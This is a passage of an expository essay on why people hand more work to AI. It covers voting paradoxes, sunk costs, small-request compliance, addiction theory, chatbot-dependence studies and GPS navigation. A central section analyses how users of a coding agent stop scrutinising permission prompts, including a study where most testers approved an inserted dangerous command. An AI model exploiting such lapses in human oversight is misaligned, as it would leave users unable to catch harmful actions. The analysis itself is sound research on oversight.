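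Voting has problems even without lobbying. As *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains, a single clear majority is guaranteed only when there is one issue with two options. Suppose three colleagues vote on whether AI should do none, half or all of their shared work. The first ranks the options none, half, all; the second, half, all, none; and the third, all, none, half. None then beats half, half beats all, and all beats none, each by two votes to one, so the outcome depends on which pair they vote on last.

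The wording of the question matters too. Living Economics asks whether people 75 years ago would have accepted the car if a visitor from space had offered it along with 40,000 deaths a year, global warming and suburban sprawl. Many might have refused, but the question mentions few benefits of cars beyond fast travel. In the social media experiment, a ballot based on what Instagram's users would pay would have kept the platform, since only 46% valued it negatively, but a ballot based on the survey question would have abolished it.

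A vote also leaves out people who aren't born yet. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI helps each generation make better decisions with the knowledge it inherits, but the next generation is worse off because of the lost learning. If people cared only about themselves, every generation would vote to keep the AI, and general knowledge could still collapse. Putting the large question to a vote helps only if voters care how later generations fare.

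### Asking the large question

If the problem is that people were never asked to make the large choice, the natural remedy is to ask them. Kahn's pledges would do this for a railway, and a subscription could do it for a bank's telephone line. Junior posts are harder to protect this way, because a firm that pays to train people can't stop them from leaving. The firms in an industry could instead decide together how many trainees to support and share the cost.

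In July 2026, employees of AI companies made an attempt of this kind for automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work. The letter doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem: each has reason to continue as long as its rivals do, even if all would prefer to slow down together. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted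 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories all work for companies that build AI, so their signatures aren't evidence of what the wider public would choose.

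## Sunk costs, small first requests and the growth of permissions

Competition can keep companies delegating when they would prefer to slow down. A person with no rivals may also keep delegating because of what she has already delegated. Someone who has spent weeks setting up an AI system may give it more work to avoid wasting that effort. Someone who has agreed to a small request may find it harder to refuse a bigger one. In both cases, an earlier handover makes a later one more likely, but the psychology and the quality of the evidence differ.

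### Money and effort already spent

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that a person has spent and can't get back. No later choice can change it, so it is no reason to prefer one option to another. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already put something into it.

In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a company's financial vice-president. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while the others read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the choice and seen it go badly gave the division they had chosen $13.1 million on average. In the other three conditions, the average for the chosen division was between $8.3 million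 and $9.4 million.

Staw thought the students were trying to justify their first decision. They may also have believed in the division they picked, but students whose choice had gone well presumably believed in theirs too, and they gave it only $9.2 million.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) took the first 60 people who came to buy $15 season tickets at a university theatre and gave some of them, at random, an unexpected discount of $2 or $7. Everyone had been ready to pay full price, so the discount had nothing to do with how much they liked plays. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to an average of 4.1 of the five plays, and people with a discount went to about 3.3. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

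Later evidence is mixed. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked over 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine holding a ticket for a football match on a freezing day. People were more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect on an imaginary decision. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold water disinfectant door to door in Zambia and gave random discounts after households had agreed to a price, much as the theatre did. Households that paid more were no more likely to use it. So sunk costs do influence people, but they don't reliably make people use what they have bought.

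### Prompts, workflows and stored context

Suppose that by May the analyst has put 60 hours into her AI system. She has written prompts, arranged her week around them and stored notes on how her company counts things. The system saves her three hours a week. A rival system would save her four, but moving everything to it would take 20 hours.

The 60 hours are sunk, since she has spent them whether she stays or leaves. The 20 hours are a *switching cost* and should count, because she spends them only if she leaves. The rival saves her an hour a week, so switching is worthwhile if she expects to use it for more than 20 weeks. If she also counts the 60 hours as a loss from leaving, she will switch only if she expects to use the rival for more than 80 weeks, and by then she will probably be comparing different systems.

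The prompts and notes are not sunk, because she can use them again. If the system can use the same notes to choose what goes to the board, handing over that decision might take her one hour of preparation instead of ten. This is a good reason to find the next handover attractive, although a colleague might think she was continuing only because of the hours she had already spent. To check her motives, she could imagine that somebody else had built the set-up and given it to her. If she would still hand over the decision, the 60 hours she spent are not her reason for doing so.

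Switching costs can keep her with a system even if she reasons correctly about sunk costs. Each note she stores makes the next task easier to delegate and the system harder to leave. If she never considers this growing switching cost, it is an internality, though the vendor may well take it into account. If she values an hour at $50 and plans 50 weeks ahead, a switching cost of 20 hours is worth $1,000, so the vendor can charge her up to $20 a week more than an equally good rival before she leaves. Taking work back from AI also has a switching cost, which rises if her own skill has declined.

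Escalation and melioration lead to different behaviour when delegation goes badly. In July a director asks the analyst about a loss that the report left out. A meliorator compares what each option yields now, and takes the decisions back if her own selection has come to look better than the system's. An analyst who escalates keeps delegating and writes a longer prompt, much as Staw's students gave the most money to a division that they had chosen and that had then done badly.

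None of these experiments involved AI, but the theatre design would be easy to adapt. A company could sell a year's subscription to an AI tool at one price, refund part of it to a random half of the buyers and compare how much work the two halves delegate. The effect of time spent on set-up is harder to isolate, because a person who has spent 60 hours on prompts has also learned how to use the system.

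### A small request before a large one

Salespeople have long believed that a customer who agrees to something small will then agree to more. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, tested this on housewives in Palo Alto, California. The large request was to let five or six men into the woman's home for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the household products. Of the 36 women who received only this request, 22% agreed. Of the 36 whom the researchers had also asked, three days earlier, to answer eight questions about soap, 53% agreed.

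In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed if they had received no earlier request. If a different person had asked them two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful.

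Later researchers found much smaller effects. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) put the correlation between getting a small request first and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that corresponds to about 58% agreeing after a small request and 42% agreeing without one. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, the correlation was about 0.32. The meta-analysis also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, meaning a request to help other people or a good cause.

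Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled studies in which people first did something good and then had a chance to behave well or badly. An initial good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. The effect in those studies was 0.44 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21. They left out studies with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research, so their figure can't be applied to such requests.

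The most direct check is *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, which repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small first request increased compliance with the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it made no significant difference in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general. According to the paper, no one has since found an effect as large as the one from 1966.

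### Why one yes might lead to another

The usual explanation is self-perception. People learn what they are like partly by watching what they do, so a woman who answers questions about soap may conclude that she is the sort of person who helps with surveys. A related explanation is that people want to be consistent, so they feel awkward about refusing after they have agreed once. Under either explanation, someone who refuses a first request should be less helpful afterwards.

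*To comply or not comply* describes a field experiment on this prediction. The researchers phoned 30 people with a survey of eight questions, which almost anyone would accept, and 32 others with a survey of 50 questions, which almost anyone would refuse. Later, a different organisation asked everyone to answer 30 questions. Those who had accepted the short survey were more willing than people who had received no earlier call, and those who had refused the long one were less willing.

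Other results fit poorly with the self-perception explanation. People should infer more about themselves from doing a big favour than a small one, yet the 1984 meta-analysis found no link between the effort of the first request and the size of the effect. An incentive for the first request did make a difference, as expected if people can attribute their agreement to the reward. Dolinski (2009) found in two small studies that people normally face several requests a day and grant some while refusing others. It is hard to see how answering eight questions about soap could shape a woman's view of herself for three days if a dozen other people had asked her for things in between.

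None of this applies when the analyst delegates on her own initiative, because nobody has asked her for anything. It might apply if a manager asks her, as a small favour to the team, to try the system on one report, and three weeks later someone from IT asks her to use it for all of them. But her manager's power over her could also explain her agreement, without any theory about self-image.

Research on small first requests applies less well to an AI system that keeps asking for permission, partly because letting it run a command is not a good deed. Timing also weakens the match. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person or a different one made it. The small first request raised compliance except when the same person asked again immediately, as an AI system does when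 it asks for one permission after another in a single session.

### What users of a coding agent approve

An AI agent is a system that can act as well as answer, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. *Permission creep* is the gradual widening of what an agent may access or do without asking. It can continue after the delegation level has stopped rising. At d = 1, the analyst might still approve every email her agent sends at first, then only those to the board, and eventually none.

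The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For most of its history it asked the user before running a command or changing a file, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. The two figures may not cover the same users or the same kinds of prompt, so the difference doesn't show that people have become less careful.

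Many users also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

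A standing rule can outlast the reason for it. Someone who writes one to get through a busy afternoon may still have it months later, and unlike a prompt, it doesn't appear on her screen to remind her.

An approval rate of 97% is hard to interpret because most commands are harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval to run 1,000 commands, 10 of which would do damage. A careful user refuses those 10 and another 20 that she considers unnecessary. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user stops, on average, only 0.3 of the 10 damaging ones.

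To test how carefully people check permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

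These testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval, and it has an interest in people letting its agent work for longer. But nearly seven out of eight testers approved a command that should have alarmed them, so users who are slightly more careful with their own code could still make many mistakes.

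### Habit

Permission creep could come from compliance with growing requests, habituation to the prompts, or trust that the agent has earned. Compliance is the least promising explanation. Permission requests don't necessarily get bigger over a session, and users do refuse more substantial ones. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so an earlier yes evidently doesn't commit them to accepting the next request. This evidence is limited, however, because an agent often presents its plan before it asks about individual commands, and users who reject a plan may just want a different one.

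Habituation means paying less attention to something because it keeps recurring. It would explain the difference between plans, which come up occasionally and vary, and commands, which come up dozens or hundreds of times a day and look much alike. It would also explain the testers' decline from 17% to 5%. That decline would be stronger evidence if the dangerous command had appeared at a random point for each tester, which Anthropic doesn't claim. Testers who had already dealt with 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

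Habituation within the session explains at most 12 percentage points of the miss rate. About 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have learned to ignore such prompts long before the study, or they may not have understood the command, in which case seeing fewer prompts would not have helped.

A study of phone users provides independent evidence of habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues had people install apps over three weeks and showed them warnings about the access each app requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. This suggests that repetition itself causes some of the decline, since changing a warning's appearance adds no information.

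Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in the oversight of AI agents, where developers complain that approval work has become stultifying. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This allows a more charitable reading of the 39% and the 97%. A developer who studies the plan and then approves the steps with little scrutiny is using her attention where it does the most good, provided the agent sticks to the plan.

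### Trust earned by a good record

Anthropic attributes much of the change to trust. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, as one would expect if each good session added a little confidence.

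Greater use of automatic approval among experienced users also has explanations other than growing trust. The product required approval by default, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but only found the setting later. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and someone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication the following February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to let the agent work alone from the beginning. Separating growing trust from this kind of selection would require following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

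Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee Claude, but do so by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each step. If so, people have given up less control than the rising share of automatic approval suggests.

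Experienced users interrupt Claude nearly twice as often as less experienced users, but how reassuring this is depends on their reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted into categories, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Few of these reasons show that a user was looking out for harm. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, and experienced users probably set harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in a heading about users who "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still leave 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted.

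Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this pattern if Claude had earned their trust, though Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. But if fewer interventions among staff and more interruptions among customers both count as signs of healthy trust, we can't tell from either number whether the trust is healthy without knowing whether people step in at the right moments.

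Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. A good record helps calibrate trust for common errors, since a developer who has watched an agent fix 200 small bugs has a fair idea of how well it fixes them. It helps much less with rare disasters. If one command in 1,000 caused serious damage, there would still be about a 61% chance of no such damage in 500 commands. People who have stopped reading commands may also overlook less serious damage, which makes the record look better than it is.

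Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible, so most misplaced trust there probably does little harm. But people appeared to be involved in only 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic says this is partly because nobody can approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps.

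Researchers could tell whether trust or habituation causes permission creep by watching how users respond to errors and to breaks from the prompts. Tomašev and colleagues note that people quickly withdraw trust in automation when it fails unexpectedly. If trust is the cause, users who have just lost a file should go back to approving commands by hand, and careful users should widen permissions mainly for the tasks that have gone well. If habituation is the cause, users should catch more dangerous commands after a few days away from the prompts, whatever the agent's record. A company could measure how many they catch by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers. Telling users afterwards whether they caught it would also give them rare evidence about their own attention.

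For now, habituation seems the best explanation for why people approve commands they shouldn't, and trust probably accounts for part of the move to automatic approval. The two can also combine. A user whose agent has done well for a month reads its prompts less closely. Once she has stopped reading them, each prompt takes a few seconds and gives her almost no protection, so switching them off is easy. By then she has already given up most of the protection, without ever deciding to, by approving one prompt after another with less and less attention.

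### When the default changes

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. People who had chosen another setting could keep it. For everyone else, the new default widened the agent's permissions without their choosing to grant more, so the change can be explained without a theory about their habits or self-image.

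Making automatic approval the default may be safer for people who were approving everything anyway, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. But it makes the trend harder to study. When manual approval was the default, users who turned it off had made a choice, and researchers could ask why. Users who now run the agent on automatic approval may trust it, or may never have opened the settings.

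## Addiction as melioration, and whether heavy AI reliance fits

Some heavy users of AI chatbots say they are addicted to them. Others keep using AI for work or study even though they think it is making them worse at those tasks. Herrnstein and Prelec's 1992 theory explains drug addiction as melioration, and its claims about payoffs are specific enough to check whether heavy AI use works the same way.

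### How a drug can lose value and still win

In this theory, taking a drug makes later use less rewarding, because tolerance develops, and also makes the rest of life less rewarding, through lost jobs and quarrels at home. Heyman (1996), in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction*, pointed out that how often people do something depends on its value relative to the alternatives. People can therefore take a drug more often while getting less from it, provided that it also spoils the alternatives.

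In *Addiction*, Heyman (2013) derives a theory of the same form from three assumptions: past choices change what people prefer, people always choose the better option, and they can judge options one at a time or as a series. His example is a guest whose host keeps offering him brandy. The guest values each glass more than refusing it, but his family will disown him if he comes home drunk again. He accepts every glass if he considers them one at a time, but refuses even the first if he considers the whole evening and its consequences.

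In a less extreme example of Heyman's, choosing occasion by occasion leads to taking the drug about 80% of the time, while the best overall mix includes it only about 18% of the time. Heyman uses curves, but two invented straight lines give the same percentages. If x is the drug's share of recent choices, the drug is worth 80 − 72x and the alternative is worth 40 − 22x, so the average payoff is 40 + 18x − 50x².

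| Drug's share of choices | Value of the drug | Value of the alternative | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 18% | 67 | 36 | 41.6 |
| 50% | 44 | 29 | 36.5 |
| 80% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The drug is the better choice until its share reaches 80%, where the value of both options has fallen to 22.4 and the user is much worse off than before his first dose. If the alternative had stayed at 40, he would have stopped at about 56%. He continues to 80% because the drug damages the rest of his life, even though the drug's value to him also falls with each step.

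Heyman then gives the user a better alternative, one that becomes more valuable the more time he spends on it and that the drug doesn't undermine. Drug use now stays moderate, and choosing occasion by occasion leads to nearly the same result as choosing the best mix. The user still ignores the later effects of his choices, but this now does little harm. In the straight-line example, if the alternative is always worth 70, he takes the drug 14% of the time instead of the optimal 7%, which lowers his average payoff by less than 1%.

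Heyman supports this with an experiment by Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues, in which rats took large amounts of cocaine for weeks. When the rats could choose between cocaine and saccharin, they typically chose saccharin more than 75% of the time. When the researchers then made saccharin slower to arrive and harder to earn, the rats chose cocaine more often, but never more than half the time.

### Quitting and relapse

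Heyman argues that addicts can still choose, and his main evidence is that most of them quit. In US surveys, most people who had ever been addicted to an illegal drug had stopped by age 30, and about 80% had stopped by about age 42. Most had received no treatment. Their reasons for quitting included money, fear of jail and wanting to be a better parent. Heyman contrasts addiction with diabetes, which such reasons don't cure.

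Heyman also fitted equations to the largest of these surveys. The equations imply that half of the people who become dependent on cocaine stop within about four years, compared with about fifteen years for alcohol. For each drug, the chance of stopping in a given year did not depend on how long ago the dependence began. He infers that further exposure to a drug doesn't make it harder to quit.

This inference is weaker than the evidence that most people quit. As people get older, they often get jobs and have children, which gives them more reason to stop. If years of drug use also made stopping harder, the two effects could cancel out and leave the yearly chance of quitting constant. The survey also relied on people's memories, and it could not include anyone who had died of their addiction.

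Holton and Berridge, in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, accept that many addicts quit, and add that anaesthetists and airline pilots are remarkably good at it when they would lose their jobs for failing a random drug test. But they argue that relapse counts against treating addiction as ordinary choice. People who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug again than people who never started are to take it. If addiction were a matter of ordinary choice, they should be the least likely to take it, because they know how bad addiction is and have no more withdrawal to fear.

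Heyman (1996) explains relapse as a return to judging one occasion at a time. This does not explain why someone who has learned to consider the total would stop. In his reply, *How do people choose between local and global bookkeeping?* (1996), Ainslie accepts that melioration is probably important in new addictions but attributes the later difficulty to bargaining between a person's present and future selves.

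An invented example shows how such bargaining can work. Suppose a drink is worth 6 to a woman tonight and staying sober is worth 10 to her tomorrow. She divides any value by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. Yesterday she compared 3 for the drink with 3.3 for staying sober, and planned to stay sober. Tonight she compares 6 with 5, and drinks. But if she treats tonight's choice as deciding tonight and the next three nights, drinking is worth 12.5 and staying sober 12.8. She therefore stays sober as long as she believes that one exception will lead to others. Even if she knows the best overall plan, she can still abandon it whenever she finds a convincing reason why tonight is different.

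Holton and Berridge attribute relapse to craving. In their account, addictive drugs act on the brain's dopamine system and create an intense desire that doesn't depend on whether the person enjoys the drug or expects to. They describe an experiment in which Cindy Wyvell trained rats to associate a sound with sugar and to press a lever for sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine, directly into the brains of some of them. These rats showed no more pleasure in the sugar than the others, and in silence they pressed the lever no more often. But when they heard the sound, they pressed it more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more often than the other rats.

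Craving of this sort would explain why cues set off a relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Holton and Berridge think it makes resisting difficult, especially when the stakes are unclear. They don't think it makes addicts helpless, since smokers on a plane manage to wait until they land.

In Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988), addicts make no mistake. They know how today's consumption will affect them later but care much more about the near future, so someone who is already addicted may reasonably prefer continuing to withdrawal. Holton and Berridge point out that the theory relies on outside factors to explain how people become addicted. Rational addiction and melioration also predict different responses to a future price rise. A rational addict who hears that cigarettes will cost twice as much next year should start cutting down now, because a strong habit will be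 expensive to keep, whereas a meliorator would carry on until the price went up.

### What AI would have to do

For heavy AI use to follow the same path as drug addiction, using AI has to lower both its own value, A, and the value of the alternative, H. A meliorator starts using AI only if A is greater than H. Once her level of use settles, her average payoff is A, because either A and H are equal or she uses AI for everything. If she is then worse off than before she started, A must have fallen below the original H, and so below its own original value. H must have fallen too, because it is now no higher than A.

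The psychiatric criteria for addiction that Heyman uses also describe people who keep using a drug despite the significant problems it causes. Melioration doesn't require people to recognize the harm, and many of Herrnstein's players never did.

### Whether AI loses its appeal

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured how the appeal of AI changes over a month. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal, and randomly assigned people to them. They also assigned some people to discuss emotional topics and others politics.

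After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had become slightly less interested in the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Helpfulness ratings were similar for both versions and stayed stable over the month, although people came to rate emotional conversations as less helpful compared with political ones.

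So AI became a little less valuable as company with use, but mostly kept its value as a tool. But a month of short conversations is a very different test from a year of delegated work. Someone who rates each answer as it comes might also not notice that she is getting worse at instructing and checking the AI.

Unlike cocaine, work tools also improve every few months. If the improvements outweigh the effect of the analyst's declining skill, A doesn't fall, and she is not on a primrose path even if she delegates too much.

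### Whether AI spoils the alternatives

The main alternative to using a work tool is doing the work oneself, and trials of unaided performance give mixed evidence on whether using AI makes people worse at it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on AI. Some described a decline in their own abilities, including a programmer who thought their coding skills were beginning to atrophy because they now spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it.

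The same programmer also felt pressure to work faster, which made hours of unaided work hard to justify. This pressure lowers the value of unaided work too, but it comes from other people's expectations. The programmer could not have prevented it by using AI less, so it isn't an internality, and a theory of addiction based on a person's own choices doesn't cover it.

The alternative to a companion chatbot is other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or whatever the person liked). Participants received $100 for completing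 the study, according to OpenAI's accompanying report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores. One would expect this if chatbots made human company less rewarding. But the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how four weeks of using ChatGPT compares with not using it.

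The randomized comparisons gave small and mixed results. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The voice results are hard to interpret because voice also led people to talk for longer, and holding daily use constant excludes any harm from that extra time.

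In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one made no discernible difference to loneliness or social connection. An earlier survey of people who use companion chatbots, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but people with few friends may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Even someone who sees friends less often might enjoy seeing them just as much, so this evidence doesn't establish that chatbots make other people's company less valuable.

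### Knowing the harm and carrying on

Several of Milton and colleagues' participants kept using AI despite drawbacks they recognized and accepted. One said they turned to AI too quickly, even though doing the work themselves would probably be good for them. Another got better grades by having AI do their schoolwork but learned less. These people also got something in return. A third used AI to get through material they expected to be no help later on, which may be sensible.

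Some users report failed attempts to quit, which look more like addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments. They distinguish people hooked on role-playing stories, on a simulated friend or partner, and on endless questions and answers. They think all three types are attracted by getting exactly what they want with hardly any effort. Users described conflict with the rest of their lives, and relapse after trying to stop.

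*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) contains similar accounts. One user had exchanged nearly 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Others regretted relying on AI for study or work because they had submitted text with invented facts, been embarrassed and lost confidence. Their regret fits addiction poorly, since someone caught out once may check more carefully next time.

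Posts like these show that some people struggle to stop, but not how common this is, because the researchers looked for people discussing addiction. The relapses also fit bargaining or craving at least as well as melioration, because a user who has posted about the harm and deleted the app already knows the overall effect of using it. Shen and colleagues suggest that a substitute activity may work better for people hooked on role-play than for the other types, which would fit Heyman's point about good alternatives, but they base this on what users thought had helped.

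Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of wanting without liking by tracking how much each participant liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended. For 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependence, because about a quarter of people would show the same pattern if the two measures rose or fell at random, independently of each other. The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative. Warm chatbots produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, and warm chatbots combined with emotional topics produced one for every 11.

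These cases are a long way from addiction. On average, sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, which is a fairly ordinary reason to feel sad. The researchers also set the schedule of conversations, so the trial could not show whether people would have increased their use if left to themselves. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants could talk for longer than the required five minutes, but average daily use stayed at around five minutes throughout.

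### Do dependence scales measure dependence?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers are treating ordinary behaviour as a disorder. They count at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use. They say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harmful consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, and that existing studies of chatbots don't provide it. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about questionnaires that borrow the same criteria and combine the answers into a single score.

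An analyst with a deadline might report on a questionnaire that she feels uneasy without AI, and she would say the same about her spreadsheet program. Her answer shows that she relies on AI, but not that relying on it has made her worse off.

Milton and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. People who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales, including one about being unable to bear losing access. They described their dependence as using AI several times a day, saving time, and handing over their learning and decisions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Scales that measure distress and emotional need may therefore miss people who have delegated more than they would like. Some of the 74 may also have used "dependent" loosely, as people do when they say they depend on their car.

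None of these scales measures the payoffs in Herrnstein and Prelec's theory. Researchers could measure them more directly by paying a random half of a group of heavy users to stop using AI for two months, and asking everyone each week how rewarding they found their own work or the company of friends. If AI use had been making these alternatives less rewarding, they should gradually become more rewarding for the people who stopped. If nothing changed, the damage might take longer than two months to undo, or the users might have been choosing AI because it was better.

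## Satellite navigation and the loss of wayfinding

Some drivers have relied on satellite navigation for about twenty years, longer than anyone has relied on a chatbot, so researchers have had time to notice whether delegating a skill for years destroys it. A GPS (Global Positioning System) receiver works out its position from satellite signals, and a phone or car uses that position to give turn-by-turn directions. People who follow these directions delegate *wayfinding*, the skill of choosing a route and keeping to it.

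A driver might first use GPS to reach a town she has never visited. It works well, so she starts using it for places she has been to once or twice, and later for nearly every trip because it also warns her about traffic. After a few years she has stopped learning routes because she no longer has to remember them. She never decided to stop, though she had a good reason for each new use of GPS.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked drivers how often they used GPS in various situations, such as trips to new or familiar places. Thirteen of the drivers answered again about three years later, and their reliance had risen by a total of 5.5 points across seven questions, each scored from 1 to 5. They knew they were using GPS more, since they reported it themselves, but their sense of being dependent on it had not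 risen significantly.

### Learning less along the way

In a 2008 experiment described by Dahmani and Bohbot, Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and the third had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At the end of each route, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group with no aid.

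This comparison favoured the third group, which had walked every route twice. Paper maps are a fairer comparison. In 2019, Ishikawa found that people estimated directions about equally well after using GPS or a paper map. Miola, Muffato and colleagues include that result in their review of 23 studies, *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024).

The GPS walkers in the 2008 study also travelled further and stopped more often than both other groups. According to The Psychologist, the researchers thought that people were unfamiliar with the device, that its screen was often too small to show both the walker and the destination, and that people looked at it instead of their surroundings. The first two problems have probably lessened since then.

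The trade-off is clearer in a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, also in the review, in which people following GPS-style directions made fewer wayfinding errors than people with a map or compass display but learned the layout less well. The Turkish pupils with plain GPT-4 similarly did better in practice and worse in the exam. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding Behavior* describes an experiment in which people whose device showed a route just followed it and remembered the scenes along the way poorly.

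In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (2017), Javadi, Emo and colleagues trained 24 people in the streets of Soho, London. The next day, they scanned the participants' brains while showing them ten films of new routes through the area. In five films, participants had to work out the shortest way at each junction, and they were right about 80% of the time. In the other five, the researchers told them which button to press.

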